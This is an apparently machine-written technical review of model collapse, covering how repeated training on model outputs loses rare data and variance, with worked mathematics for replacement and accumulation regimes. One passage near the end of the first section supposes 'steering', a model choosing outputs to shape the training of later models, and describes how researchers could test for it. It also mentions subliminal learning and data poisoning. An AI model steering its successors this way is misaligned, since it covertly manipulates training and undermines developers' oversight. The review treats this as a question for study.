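# Model collapse and self-consuming training loops: what the experiments show about successive generations of AI models

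## How model outputs become training data, and how the effect is measured

Model collapse is the degradation of generative AI models over repeated rounds of training in which each new model learns at least partly from the output of earlier ones. A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training examples. People publish large amounts of model output on the web, where developers collect much of their training data, so one model's output can end up in the next model's training data without anyone planning it. A sequence of models linked in this way is called a self-consuming loop, and each round of training a model and sampling from it is called a generation. Generation 0 trains only on real data, meaning data that no model in the loop produced, as opposed to synthetic data, which the models in the loop generate.

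*The Curse of Recursion*, a preprint by Ilia Shumailov and co-authors, introduced the name "model collapse" in May 2023. Five weeks later, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, 2023) proposed "model autophagy disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease, which cattle catch by eating the remains of other cattle. "Model collapse" became the usual term, although *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies at least eight senses in which researchers use it.

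Most research on these loops examines whether a loop converges, what it converges to, and what causes the changes between generations. A further question is whether any of those changes come from steering, in which a model produces particular outputs because of the effect they will have on later models.

### What training does to probabilities

A generative model assigns a probability to every output it could produce. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the developer's goal as bringing the model's distribution close to the unknown distribution that the dataset came from. A language model works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens.

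Language models learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts the model's parameters to make the training data as probable as possible. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the training texts lowers the probability of other texts. In the simplest model, a table of frequencies, maximum likelihood is counting. A phrase that fills 3 of 10,000 places in the corpus gets a probability of 0.0003. A phrase that never occurs gets a probability of zero, so the model can never produce it.

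Neural networks generalise, so they can give a nonzero probability to text that is absent from their training data. They still learn the frequencies of that data, whether people or models wrote it. Riis (2026) proves a version of this in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. A model that learns to predict the next token from a large collection of published texts recovers that collection's next-token probabilities, or the closest approximation its design allows.

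### How outputs reach later training sets

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2007 and regularly releases 200 to 400 tebibytes of text, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's account of building a training corpus from that text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) lists the steps that turn the crawl into a corpus: filtering web addresses, extracting the text, filtering by language and quality, removing near-duplicates and reformatting personal information. None of these steps checks whether a person or a model wrote the page. AI-generated pictures also enter training data through web scraping. In the conference version of *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found pictures from four earlier image generators in LAION-5B, a web-scraped dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

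Developers also add synthetic data on purpose. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used a model to rephrase web text for a training corpus, partly because strict quality filters had removed 90% of the text from earlier corpora. A company can also reuse outputs that never reach the web. Its developers take answers that a model gave during one stage of training and use them as examples in a later stage.

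### One turn of the loop

*Context Collapse* (2026) reduces the loop to two operations, fit and sample. Fit model 0 to real data. Sample a synthetic dataset from it. Fit model 1 to that dataset, sample again, and so on. Between sampling and the next fit, the developer may mix in other data, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, write the mixture as

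p(next) = α · p(model) + β · p(previous) + γ · p(real)

where the three weights sum to one. The weight α is the share that comes from the newest model, β the share from the data of the generation before, and γ the share from the original distribution.

Each generation introduces errors. A finite sample misses some of what the model could have produced. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. The training procedure may also favour some solutions over others. Only the first error disappears as the sample grows without limit. All three can compound, because model 2 learns to reproduce model 1's output, including its mistakes.

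How much errors compound depends on what each dataset contains. For example, a loop might start with 100 real stories, with each model writing 100 more.

| Regime | Generation 1 trains on | Generation 2 trains on | Generation 3 trains on | Synthetic share, generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 100 stories by model 0 | 100 by model 1 | 100 by model 2 | 100% |
| Accumulation | 100 original real, 100 by model 0 | 100 original real, 100 each by models 0 and 1 | 100 original real, 100 each by models 0, 1 and 2 | 75% |
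| Fresh-data loop | 100 new real, 100 by model 0 | 100 new real, 100 by model 1 | 100 new real, 100 by model 2 | 50% |

Under replacement, the original stories affect generation 3 only through the successive outputs of models 0, 1 and 2. Accumulation keeps the original stories, but their share of the dataset shrinks as the synthetic share rises to t/(t+1) at generation t. The dataset also grows, from 100 stories to 400 by generation 3, so an experiment that compares accumulation with replacement must control for size. In the fresh-data loop, the synthetic share stays at one half, and each generation brings in 100 stories that no earlier model trained on.

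A variant between the last two keeps the original 100 stories, adds 100 from the newest model, and discards the older synthetic stories. The synthetic share is again 50%, but the training data never gains new information about real stories, so the share alone is not enough to describe a loop.

Researchers disagree about which regime is closer to actual practice. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that accumulation is more realistic than replacement, citing Meta's Llama models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens over three versions.

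### Measures of decline

For text, the standard measure is test loss, also called cross-entropy. Researchers hold out some real text from training, record the probability p that the model gives to each actual next token, and average −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of an even choice among 34 tokens. When Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, its perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text fell from 115 to 34.

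Researchers can use perplexity in two ways. A later model's perplexity on real text measures how well it still predicts what people write. The first model's perplexity on a later model's output measures how typical that output is by the standard of generation 0. Low perplexity in the second case can mean that later models produce only the most predictable sentences, so it is not a sign that they are healthy.

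For images, Alemohammad and colleagues use three scores:

- Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares real and generated images as wholes. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two resulting clouds of points lie. Lower is better.
- Precision stands for quality. It is the fraction of generated images that fall close to some real image, where "close" means nearer than that real image's fifth-nearest real neighbour.
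- Recall stands for diversity. It swaps the roles and gives the fraction of real images that fall close to some generated one.

A model that produced the same flawless face every time would have a precision near 1 and a recall near 0. Many image generators have a setting that moves them partway toward this extreme, making their pictures more typical and better-looking but less varied. This sampling bias is measured by b, where b = 1 means no bias and smaller values mean stronger bias.

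For simple distributions, researchers can directly track the variance or the probability of a rare event, but the choice of measure still matters. Alemohammad and colleagues ran a loop for 2,000 generations on data with 25 separate clusters, and recall reflected the loss of clusters better than overall variance did. A few surviving clusters can be as spread out as the original 25 if they are far apart.

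### How an average stays steady while the tail goes

Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, the expected loss over all real data, from tail risk, the expected loss on only the rare data in the distribution's tail. Population risk can hold steady while tail risk gets much worse, because rare data contribute little to the overall average.

Suppose that rare forms make up 1% of the test tokens, and that a later model gives each of them a tenth of its proper probability. The loss on each rare token rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, which adds 0.023 to the average loss over the whole text. The lost probability goes to the common forms, which lowers the average by about 0.009. The net rise of 0.014 increases a perplexity of 20 to only about 20.3, although perplexity on the rare forms alone rises tenfold. A slight further improvement on common forms would cancel the rise in the average.

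If the model had given the rare forms a probability of exactly zero, the loss would have been infinite and the problem obvious. Neural language models give every token some probability, so the average loss stays finite. A form that occurs once in a million tokens may also be missing from the test text, in which case its disappearance does not raise the loss.

### Drift, bias, selection and steering

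These scores detect a change but don't identify its cause. The frequency of a single phrase can illustrate the possible causes. Suppose writers who want to call a quarrel overblown use "a storm in a teacup" 10% of the time and "a fuss about nothing" 90% of the time, and a model learns these frequencies exactly.

Random drift comes from finite sampling. If a model chooses one of two phrases 10% of the time and its output has 100 places for either, the expected count of that phrase is 10, but 7 or 13 would be unremarkable. The next model then learns the new frequency. In Riis's analysis the expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but the phrase can still disappear by chance. The probability that a phrase of frequency p is absent from M samples is (1 − p)^M, which is about 37% for a phrase at 1% and 100 samples. Under replacement, where each model trains only on the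 previous model's output, a model that merely counts phrases cannot bring back one that has disappeared.

Directed bias pushes in the same direction every generation and comes from the learner or the sampling settings. For example, a sampling temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of the two phrases are squared, so the teacup falls from 10% to 1.2% in one generation and to 0.015% in the next. Larger samples do not prevent this. The training method can also be biased. The maximum-likelihood estimate of a bell curve's variance from 100 samples, for instance, is 1% too small on average. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that this general kind of estimator bias speeds up the loss of diversity in a self-consuming loop.

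Selection happens after the model produces its outputs, when editors, search rankings, quality filters and reward signals keep some and discard others. If passages with the teacup are twice as likely as others to survive into the next training set, their share rises from 10% to 18% after one generation and to 31% after two, even if the learner is unbiased and the sampling settings don't change.

Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit spread to answers outside the nerdy style. Because model outputs were reused as training data, OpenAI then found many examples of the creatures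 in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The post gives no figure for how much of the rise came from this reuse and how much came directly from the reward.

The process at work is often harder to identify. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) finds words such as "delve" far more often in ChatGPT's scientific abstracts than in four collections of text that resemble its likely training data. This looks like a shift in one direction, but its cause is unsettled. If the model's human raters had preferred such words, the cause would be selection. A first check did not support one proposed explanation, that the words are common in the raters' own varieties of English, such as Nigerian English.

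In steering, a model would write "a storm in a teacup" because the text will enter later training data and make later models write it too. The phrase's share might rise from 10% to 18% to 31%, as it would under selection, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from frequencies alone. They can test for steering by removing the prospect of retraining. If steering caused the extra uses of the phrase, they should disappear.

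A model can influence its successor without meeting this test. Xie and Hu describe subliminal learning, in which a model with a preference for owls generates data unrelated to owls, and a second model that shares its starting point acquires the same preference by training on that data. This can happen without the first model aiming at anything. They also contrast collapse with data poisoning, in which a human attacker plants training examples to change a model's behaviour. Steering would mean that a model, rather than a human, planted such examples.

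## The mathematics of loops without real data: lost tails and shrinking variance

Under replacement, no real data enter the loop after generation 0. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, describe this regime as a worst case that real developers are unlikely to meet. Mathematicians can solve it more completely than other regimes, and the solutions show the effect of finite sampling alone.

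### How rare outcomes disappear

In the simplest loop, each model is a table of outcome frequencies, estimated by counting M outputs of the previous model. If M is 100, an outcome with a frequency of 1% has about a 37% chance of being absent from those outputs. The next model then gives it a frequency of zero, so no later model can produce it.

The outcome appears exactly once in 37% of cases, twice in 18%, and three or more times in 8%. These cases balance the loss, so the outcome's average frequency is still 1%. Its frequency changes at random with no downward bias, but it starts so close to zero that many of the changes end at zero. An outcome that starts at 50% would have to miss 100 draws in a row to vanish in one generation.

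Diversity, on the other hand, falls steadily on average. A convenient measure is H, the chance that two random outputs of the same model differ:

H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. Suppose that the new model produces two outputs. Each one repeats some item from the M samples in the training set. With probability 1/M, both repeat the same item, so they are identical. Otherwise they repeat two separate items, which the old model produced independently and which therefore differ with the old probability H. The expected value of H after one generation is

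H(next) = (1 − 1/M) · H

At M = 100, expected diversity halves about every 69 generations. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) simulated this loop, and the results matched the formula to within 0.5%.

The loop eventually produces a table with a single outcome, with probability 1, because such a table always reproduces itself and every other table has some chance of leading to one. Seddik and colleagues call this end state "total collapse", which is a stricter sense of model collapse than the loss of the tail.

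The probability that an outcome takes over equals its starting frequency, p. Its expected frequency stays at p in every generation, and its actual frequency ends at either 0 or 1, so it must end at 1 with probability p. In the earlier example, "a storm in a teacup" starts at 10%, so it takes over in a tenth of such loops, and "a fuss about nothing" takes over in the rest.

In this loop, only sampling noise changes the model from one generation to the next. With unlimited samples, the observed frequencies would equal the model's probabilities, and each model would be identical to the last. A model that the loop reproduces exactly is called a fixed point. For a frequency table with unlimited samples, every distribution is a fixed point, so nothing pulls the loop back towards the real data after an error.

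### The equivalence with genetic drift

Population geneticists have studied the same process since the early 1930s as the Wright-Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. It describes a population with a constant number M of gene copies. Each copy in the next generation comes from a randomly chosen copy in the present one, and no variant of the gene reproduces better than another. Variants become more or less common by chance, which geneticists call neutral drift, until only one remains. In a self-consuming loop, the outcomes correspond to the gene variants, and the M training samples correspond to the population. Riis proves that the word-counting loop under replacement is exactly this process.

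Before the term "model collapse" was in use, *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) studied chains of learners in which each learner infers a model from its teacher's output and passes new samples on to a student. In the simplest case, someone flips a biased coin, estimates the bias from the results, and then flips a coin with the estimated bias. Repeating this eventually produces a coin that lands on the same side every time.

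Crutchfield and Whalen also found that the loop can end differently if the learner keeps track of order. If a learner infers that 0 and 1 strictly alternate, it outputs only that alternation, so every later learner infers the same rule. Both symbols survive, but no variation remains. Riis gives the general result for models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. With unlimited samples, each fixed point of such a loop is a mixture of endlessly repeating sequences. A language model's loop may therefore end in a phrase that repeats forever, the counterpart of a single surviving gene.

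Because of the equivalence, sampling alone favours no outcome. If one loop ends with every quarrel between writers described as "a storm in a teacup", that isn't evidence that anything favoured the phrase. Running the loop many times from the same starting point would be more informative. If the phrase starts at 10% and takes over in about 10 of 100 runs, neutral drift explains the result, but if it takes over in 60, some directed bias or selection must be favouring it.

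### How long the losses take

Seddik and colleagues prove that, for a reasonably diverse starting distribution, the expected time to total collapse is between roughly M and M² generations, where M is the number of samples per generation. For a fair coin with 100 flips per generation, their bounds are 100 and 4,951. Their simulations suggest that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to M, so the lower bound is the better guide.

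Rare words go much sooner than that. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate how long a single word lasts. If it occurs c times in the original corpus, its chance of surviving t generations is at least

1 − e^(−c/t)

Suresh and colleagues calculated that a word with 100 occurrences has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 generations. A word with one occurrence in a large corpus has a 63% chance of surviving the first generation and about a 16% chance of surviving ten. A word's expected lifetime in the loop is thus roughly proportional to its original count. The researchers tested their formulas on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a million new tokens per generation. They had derived the formulas for single words, but the bounds also held closely for models that used longer contexts.

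They conclude that a loop may need a very large number of generations to forget relatively frequent words and phrases. Seddik and colleagues start from the same mathematics but expect total collapse fairly quickly, because their model predicts the next token separately for each context, so M is the number of times that context appears in the training data. A corpus of a billion words may contain a particular five-word sequence only 20 times. M is then 20 for whatever follows that sequence, and an unusual continuation can disappear within a few generations while each of its words remains common elsewhere.

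Both conclusions can therefore be right, one about vocabulary and the other about phrasing. Riis illustrates the conclusion about phrasing with a loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. Rare three-word sequences vanished over ten generations of 120,000 tokens each. The model then fell back on shorter contexts, and its text became more generic.

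### Why a bell curve narrows

A table of separate outcomes describes words better than images. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) notes that the space of possible images is nearly continuous, so an image missing from one generation's sample can still appear later. Theorists therefore usually model image loops with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with variance as the measure of diversity.

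In the one-dimensional version, each generation draws M numbers from the current curve and uses their mean and variance for the next curve. The standard unbiased estimate of the variance divides the sum of squared deviations by M − 1 instead of M, which makes it correct on average, so the new variance is the old one multiplied by a random factor that averages exactly 1. For M = 100, the factor typically differs from 1 by about 14%.

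Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in this loop goes to zero with probability 1, and that the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original distribution grows without limit. Both results hold whatever distribution the original data came from, provided that the data have some spread.

The first result can hold even though the expected variance never changes, as a simpler loop shows. Suppose the variance starts at 1 and each generation multiplies it by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. After two generations, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. Their average is still 1, but three of the four are below 1. Over more generations, the variance in a typical run shrinks, while fewer and fewer runs, with larger and larger variances, keep the average at 1.

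Logarithms turn the repeated multiplication into addition, so they describe the typical run better than the average does. For the bell curve, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/(M − 1) per generation. With M = 100, it falls by about 1.01 over 100 generations, which leaves the typical run with e^(−1.01), or 36%, of its original variance. Roughly a quarter of runs still have more variance than they started with. After 1,000 generations, the typical run has about 0.004% of its original variance, and only about 1% of runs have more than they started with.

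Alemohammad and colleagues use the theory of martingales to prove that the variance must eventually vanish. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and one that cannot become negative must settle towards some limit. The variance cannot settle towards a positive number, because each generation multiplies it by a fresh random factor that often differs from 1 by 5% or more, so the limit must be zero. Their proof covers curves in any number of dimensions.

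Each generation moves the mean by a random step whose variance is the current variance divided by M. As the variance shrinks, so do the steps, and the mean eventually settles, as Suresh and colleagues show. For large M, it ends within 0.8 original standard deviations of its starting point in about half of all runs. The distance in the theorem is unbounded because it is averaged over all runs, including the few in which the variance, and therefore the steps, become enormous. Almost every individual run therefore undergoes model collapse in the sense of vanishing variance, but the unbounded error describes the average over runs rather than a typical run.

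Suresh and colleagues also bound the speed of the narrowing. The probability that the standard deviation still exceeds a level ε after t generations is at most

(σ₀/ε) · e^(−t/(4M−1))

where σ₀ is the original standard deviation. With M = 100, this guarantees that after about 2,100 generations, at least 95% of runs have less than a tenth of their original standard deviation. The typical run gets there after about 450. Both times grow in proportion to M, so with a million samples per generation the typical run would need about 4.6 million generations.

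### Biases that accumulate

Directed bias takes far less time. One source is the maximum-likelihood estimator, which at M = 100 underestimates the variance by 1% on average. This shortfall compounds, so after 100 generations the average variance is down to 37% of the original and the typical variance to about 13%. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* proposes penalising a model during training if refitting it to its own output changes its parameters. For the bell curve, such a correction can remove the steady loss but not the random one. The variance still vanishes in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem, which assumes unbiased estimates.

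Sampling bias shrinks variance much faster than chance does. In the Gaussian loop, Alemohammad and colleagues represent this bias by multiplying the variance by b before each new sample. At b = 0.7, the expected variance after five generations is 0.7^5, or 17% of the original. With unbiased sampling and M = 100, the typical run takes about 175 generations to lose as much. Larger samples slow the random loss but not the loss from bias. For a developer with billions of samples per generation, a mild preference for typical outputs therefore threatens diversity more than chance does, at least for outputs that are not rare.

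Developers use sampling bias because it keeps outputs close to the centre of the real data. When the curve narrows quickly, the mean has little time to drift. At b = 0.7 and M = 100, it typically ends about 0.15 original standard deviations from where it began, but the outputs become nearly identical. Alemohammad and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a replacement loop with a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, trained on handwritten digits. Without sampling bias, the digits were illegible by the tenth generation, while at b = 0.8 they remained realistic but lost their variety.

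### Errors beyond the sample

The counting loop contains only one of the errors that each generation can introduce, the one that comes from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues call it statistical approximation error and regard it as the primary cause of collapse.

Functional expressivity error is a model's inability to represent its data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to two humps. If the humps are centred on −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best single curve has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. It is highest at 0, where there is almost no real data. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the second generation fits a single bell curve to data from a single bell curve, which it can do perfectly.

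Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure. Because each generation uses the same procedure, the error can recur and bias successive models in the same direction.

The errors also interact. A more flexible model can fit the real distribution better, but it can also fit the noise in a finite sample more closely. If it overfits, it may assign high probability to regions that contained no real data. The next model is then trained on many examples from those regions, with nothing to identify them as mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues therefore say that each kind of error can make collapse either worse or better.

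### How a missing tail stops progress

The losses described so far affect both what a loop can still produce and how much a later model gains from more data. Developers rely on scaling laws, empirical rules by which a model's test error falls as a power of the amount of training data. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) work out how these laws change when the data come from another model.

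The analysis assumes that the frequencies of items (words, facts or skills) follow a power law. The item of rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1, and values of β close to 1 give a long tail. The simplest learner memorises the correct answer for every item in its training data and fails on all others, so its error is the total probability of the items it has not seen. With N real samples, this error shrinks in proportion to N^(−(β−1)/β). For β = 3/2, the exponent is −1/3, so reducing the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data.

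If the training data instead come from a model that never produces any item beyond rank k, the error becomes, up to constant factors,

E ≈ N^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

The first term is the old scaling law. The second is the total probability of everything beyond rank k, which appears in the test data but never in the training data, and it does not depend on N. Once N exceeds about k^β, the error levels off and further synthetic data make almost no difference. Ignoring constants, for β = 3/2, a cut at rank 100 stops improvement after about 1,000 samples, at an error of 0.1, and a cut at rank 10,000 stops it after about a million samples, at an error of 0.01.

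Developers sometimes cut the tail deliberately by having a language model choose only among its most likely next tokens, but a finite training set has much the same effect. A generator that learned from N₀ real samples has mostly seen items down to about rank N₀^(1/β). Setting k to this rank in the formula gives a plateau at N₀^(−(β−1)/β), which is the generator's own error. In this model, a learner trained on more synthetic data can approach the generator's accuracy but never exceed it.

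A sampling temperature below 1 leaves every item possible but makes the tail thinner. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent β doubles from 3/2 to 3. The learner's error then falls as N^(−1/6), and reducing it to a tenth takes a million times as much data instead of a thousand. (*A Tale of Tails* describes the new exponent β′ as smaller than β, but its formula, N^(−(β−1)/β′), gives slower progress only when β′ is larger.)

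Dohmatob and colleagues argue informally that the second term grows in proportion to t, the number of generations in the loop. This seems too pessimistic if finite samples are the only cause of loss. Under Suresh and colleagues' survival rates, the items most likely to disappear do so in the first few generations, and later losses come more slowly. For β = 3/2, the missing probability after ten generations would be about 1.8 times that after one, not ten times. Deliberately favoring likely tokens in every generation could still cause much greater losses.

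Dohmatob and colleagues tested the plateau by training a small transformer, the neural network behind current language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Large divisors are rare, so the answers have a power-law tail. The first model learned from 300,000 correct examples and then generated training data for a second. As predicted, the second model's improvement tapered off as its dataset grew, and it failed to learn some divisors that a model trained on correct data had learned. Separately, text from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles had a thinner tail of surprising passages than the articles themselves.

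### What the models leave out

The counting loop treats each outcome as unrelated to the others, but neural networks generalise, so an item that has disappeared from one generation's output can come back. Gilestro measured how far trained networks depart from neutral drift. Two small networks that generated sequences spread probability onto items absent from their training data and collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts. An image autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster than predicted. A similar network went from 30 kinds of handwritten digit to one within 15 generations.

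Gilestro could reproduce each departure by adding a single adjustment to the Wright-Fisher process: a small rate of mutation towards a fixed prior distribution for the sequence networks, and a lower temperature for the autoencoder. This supports using drift as a baseline, but the direction of the departure has to be measured. Collapse is also harder to detect, because a network that spreads its probability can retain every item and still have their proportions badly wrong, so counting the surviving items understates the damage.

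Most of the formulas also assume a fixed sample size. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the fitted parameters as a random walk and identifies the schedule of sample sizes as the most important influence on it. In the counting loop, if the first generation draws 100 samples and each later generation draws twice as many as the one before, the successive losses of expected diversity are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. The total loss never exceeds about 2%, however long the loop runs. Replacing the data each generation therefore makes total collapse certain if the sample size is fixed, but not if it grows fast enough.

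Finally, in the mathematical models, each generation is fitted from scratch, and all of its output goes into the next training set. Actual language models often start from an earlier model's parameters, as in Shumailov and colleagues' own experiment with OPT-125m, and people and filters choose which outputs are used for training.

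## The mathematics of loops that keep real data: fixed points and their stability

Real data can correct the errors that build up under replacement, and a loop that estimates a single number shows how strong the correction is.

### How real data correct an estimate

Suppose that each generation estimates an average, such as the mean length of a newspaper sentence, from a dataset in which a share s is synthetic. The synthetic data centre on the current estimate m(t), and the real data centre on the true value m(0). The next estimate is therefore

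m(t+1) = s · m(t) + (1 − s) · m(0) + noise

where the noise is the chance error of a finite sample. Each generation keeps a fraction s of the previous error and adds a new chance error. At s = 0.5, half of any error disappears in one generation. At s = 0.9, this takes six or seven.

Without noise, an estimate at the true value would stay there, so the true value is a fixed point. For every s below 1 it is also stable, because other estimates move towards it. With noise, the estimate scatters around it. If the noise has the same variance v in every generation, the estimate's variance V follows the rule V(next) = s²V + v and settles at

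V = v / (1 − s²)

This is 1.3 times v at s = 0.5, 5.3 times at s = 0.9 and 50 times at s = 0.99. At s = 1, V grows by v in every generation and has no limit. (In the bell-curve loop without real data, the mean eventually settled only because its noise shrank along with the fitted variance.)

A high synthetic share s magnifies bias more than it magnifies noise. If the learner adds a constant bias c in each generation, the fixed point moves from m(0) to m(0) + c/(1 − s). The fixed point is then 2c from the truth at s = 0.5 and 10c at s = 0.9. The typical chance error at s = 0.9 is only 2.3 times that of a single generation.

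All of this assumes that each generation uses newly collected real data. If the loop reuses one fixed set, m(0) is the average of that set, and the loop settles around it, even though it differs from the true average by sampling error.

### When the best model is a stable fixed point

In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), Bertrand, Bose and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to models with many parameters. Their loop keeps the original real data and, for each real example, adds r synthetic examples from the newest model. It discards older synthetic data, and each new model starts training from the previous model's parameters. They first assume unlimited samples, which removes the sampling noise.

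Let θ* be the parameters that give real data the highest average log-probability, so that θ* is the best model in its class, though not necessarily a perfect one. Bertrand and colleagues prove that θ* is a fixed point for every ratio r. The next model maximises

(average log-probability of real data) + r · (average log-probability of the current model's outputs)

If the current model is θ*, then θ* maximises the first term by definition. It also maximises the second, because no other model can predict θ*'s outputs better than θ* itself. It therefore maximises the sum, however large r is.

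A fixed point is of little use if a slight error sends the loop away from it. Bertrand and colleagues prove that θ* is stable if

r · (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

The other symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the Wasserstein distance between the best model's distribution and the real one. Roughly, it is how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It is zero if the model can represent the data perfectly.
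- α measures how sharply the fit to real data worsens as the parameters move away from θ*. Formally, it is a lower bound on the curvature of the average log-probability there.
- L limits how quickly that curvature can change from one data point to another.

With a perfect model class, ε is zero and the condition allows r up to 1/2, or one synthetic example for every two real ones. The synthetic share must then be below 1/3. If Lε/α is 1, the share must be below 1/5. (The paper's conclusion prints 1 in place of 1/2, but the theorem's bound on how much of an error survives a generation falls below 1 only with 1/2.)

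A loop can exceed these limits without collapsing, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example of the estimated average, ε = 0 and each generation keeps a fraction s = r/(1 + r) of the previous generation's error. This fraction is below 1 for every finite r, so the loop is stable even with nine synthetic examples per real one. One of the image generators that Bertrand and colleagues tested also remained stable at r = 1. They show that some real data must remain, but otherwise leave open which condition is necessary.

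The result is also local, meaning that it applies only if the first model is close enough to θ*. The theorem does not specify how close, so it may not cover a badly trained first model. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with finite samples, the loop stays near θ* with high probability, at a distance that depends on sampling noise and on how well each training run optimises the model.

### Why accumulation limits the error

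The formula v/(1 − s²) does not apply when data accumulate, because it assumes that all the synthetic data come from the newest model. Most accumulated data come from earlier models, which had fewer errors. The error therefore need not grow without limit, even though the synthetic share s approaches 1.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculate the effect for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model estimates d weights from T real examples, whose labels contain noise of variance σ². It then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus new noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those labels. Fitting one batch of labels introduces an expected squared error of

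c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

With 10 weights, 111 examples and σ² = 1, for instance, c is 0.1.

Under replacement, each model equals the previous one plus a new, independent error. On average, the squared errors add up, so the total after n models is n · c, counting the first model, which was trained on real data.

Under accumulation, the pooled fit is the average of the fits to the separate batches, because every batch has the same inputs. The nth model therefore gives a weight of (n − 1)/n to the previous model and 1/n to the newest batch. But a fit to the newest batch is itself the previous model plus a new error, so

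model n = model (n − 1) + (new error)/n

Dividing an error by n divides its square by n². The total is c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.645c.

To control for the growing amount of data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a dataset that grows just as fast but consists entirely of the newest model's output. The nth model then has n times as many examples as the first, which reduces the squared error it adds to c/n. The total is c · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows like the logarithm of n. Without the older data, larger datasets therefore slow the growth of the error but do not stop it.

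| Models fitted (n) | Replacement | Growing, wholly synthetic dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

*Expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's error, calculated from the formulas above.*

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues write that accumulation avoids model collapse, they mean that the error stays bounded, though the model does not return to the truth. In the equation for model n, the average change from one model to the next is zero, as it is under replacement, but with accumulation the changes become so small that the model settles near its starting point. The first model already has about 61% of the eventual squared error.

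In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), Dey and Donoho prove that the same multiples hold beyond linear regression, for a broad group of statistical models called exponential families. These include the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions, and logistic regression, which resembles the last layer of a language model. The bound means that however long the loop runs, the final model is at least as accurate as one trained on 60% of the original real data alone. Their proof fixes the number of generations and then lets the sample size grow without limit, so it does not show how many samples a very long loop needs.

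### When accumulation still fails

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, give a bound for finite samples. If each generation's sample size is at least a certain power of the logarithm of the number of generations, the last model's error is, with high probability, of the same order as the first model's. The required sample size therefore grows very slowly with the number of generations, and the result holds even as the share of real data approaches zero.

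The proof requires a smooth model, in which a slight change to the parameters changes log-probabilities only slightly. Barzilai and Shamir show what can go wrong without this smoothness. In one example, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter that shifts a little probability to the region between 2 and 3. Half of that probability is spread evenly over the region, and half forms a spike that narrows drastically as the parameter increases.

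After training on n real points, the first model is almost perfect and gives the distant region a probability of only about 1/(4n). The loop then draws n samples from this model, and in roughly a fifth of runs at least one lands in the distant region. The second model can give that point a very high likelihood by placing the spike on it and increasing the parameter to narrow the spike. Maximum likelihood favors this fit so strongly that the second model ends up far from the true distribution, even though half of its training data are real.

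This example requires a different family of models for each sample size. A second construction uses a single family that collapses at every sample size, meaning that the model's distribution moves far from the real one. Larger samples delay the collapse, but the delay can grow as slowly as log log n, which rises only from 1.9 at a thousand samples to 3.0 at a billion.

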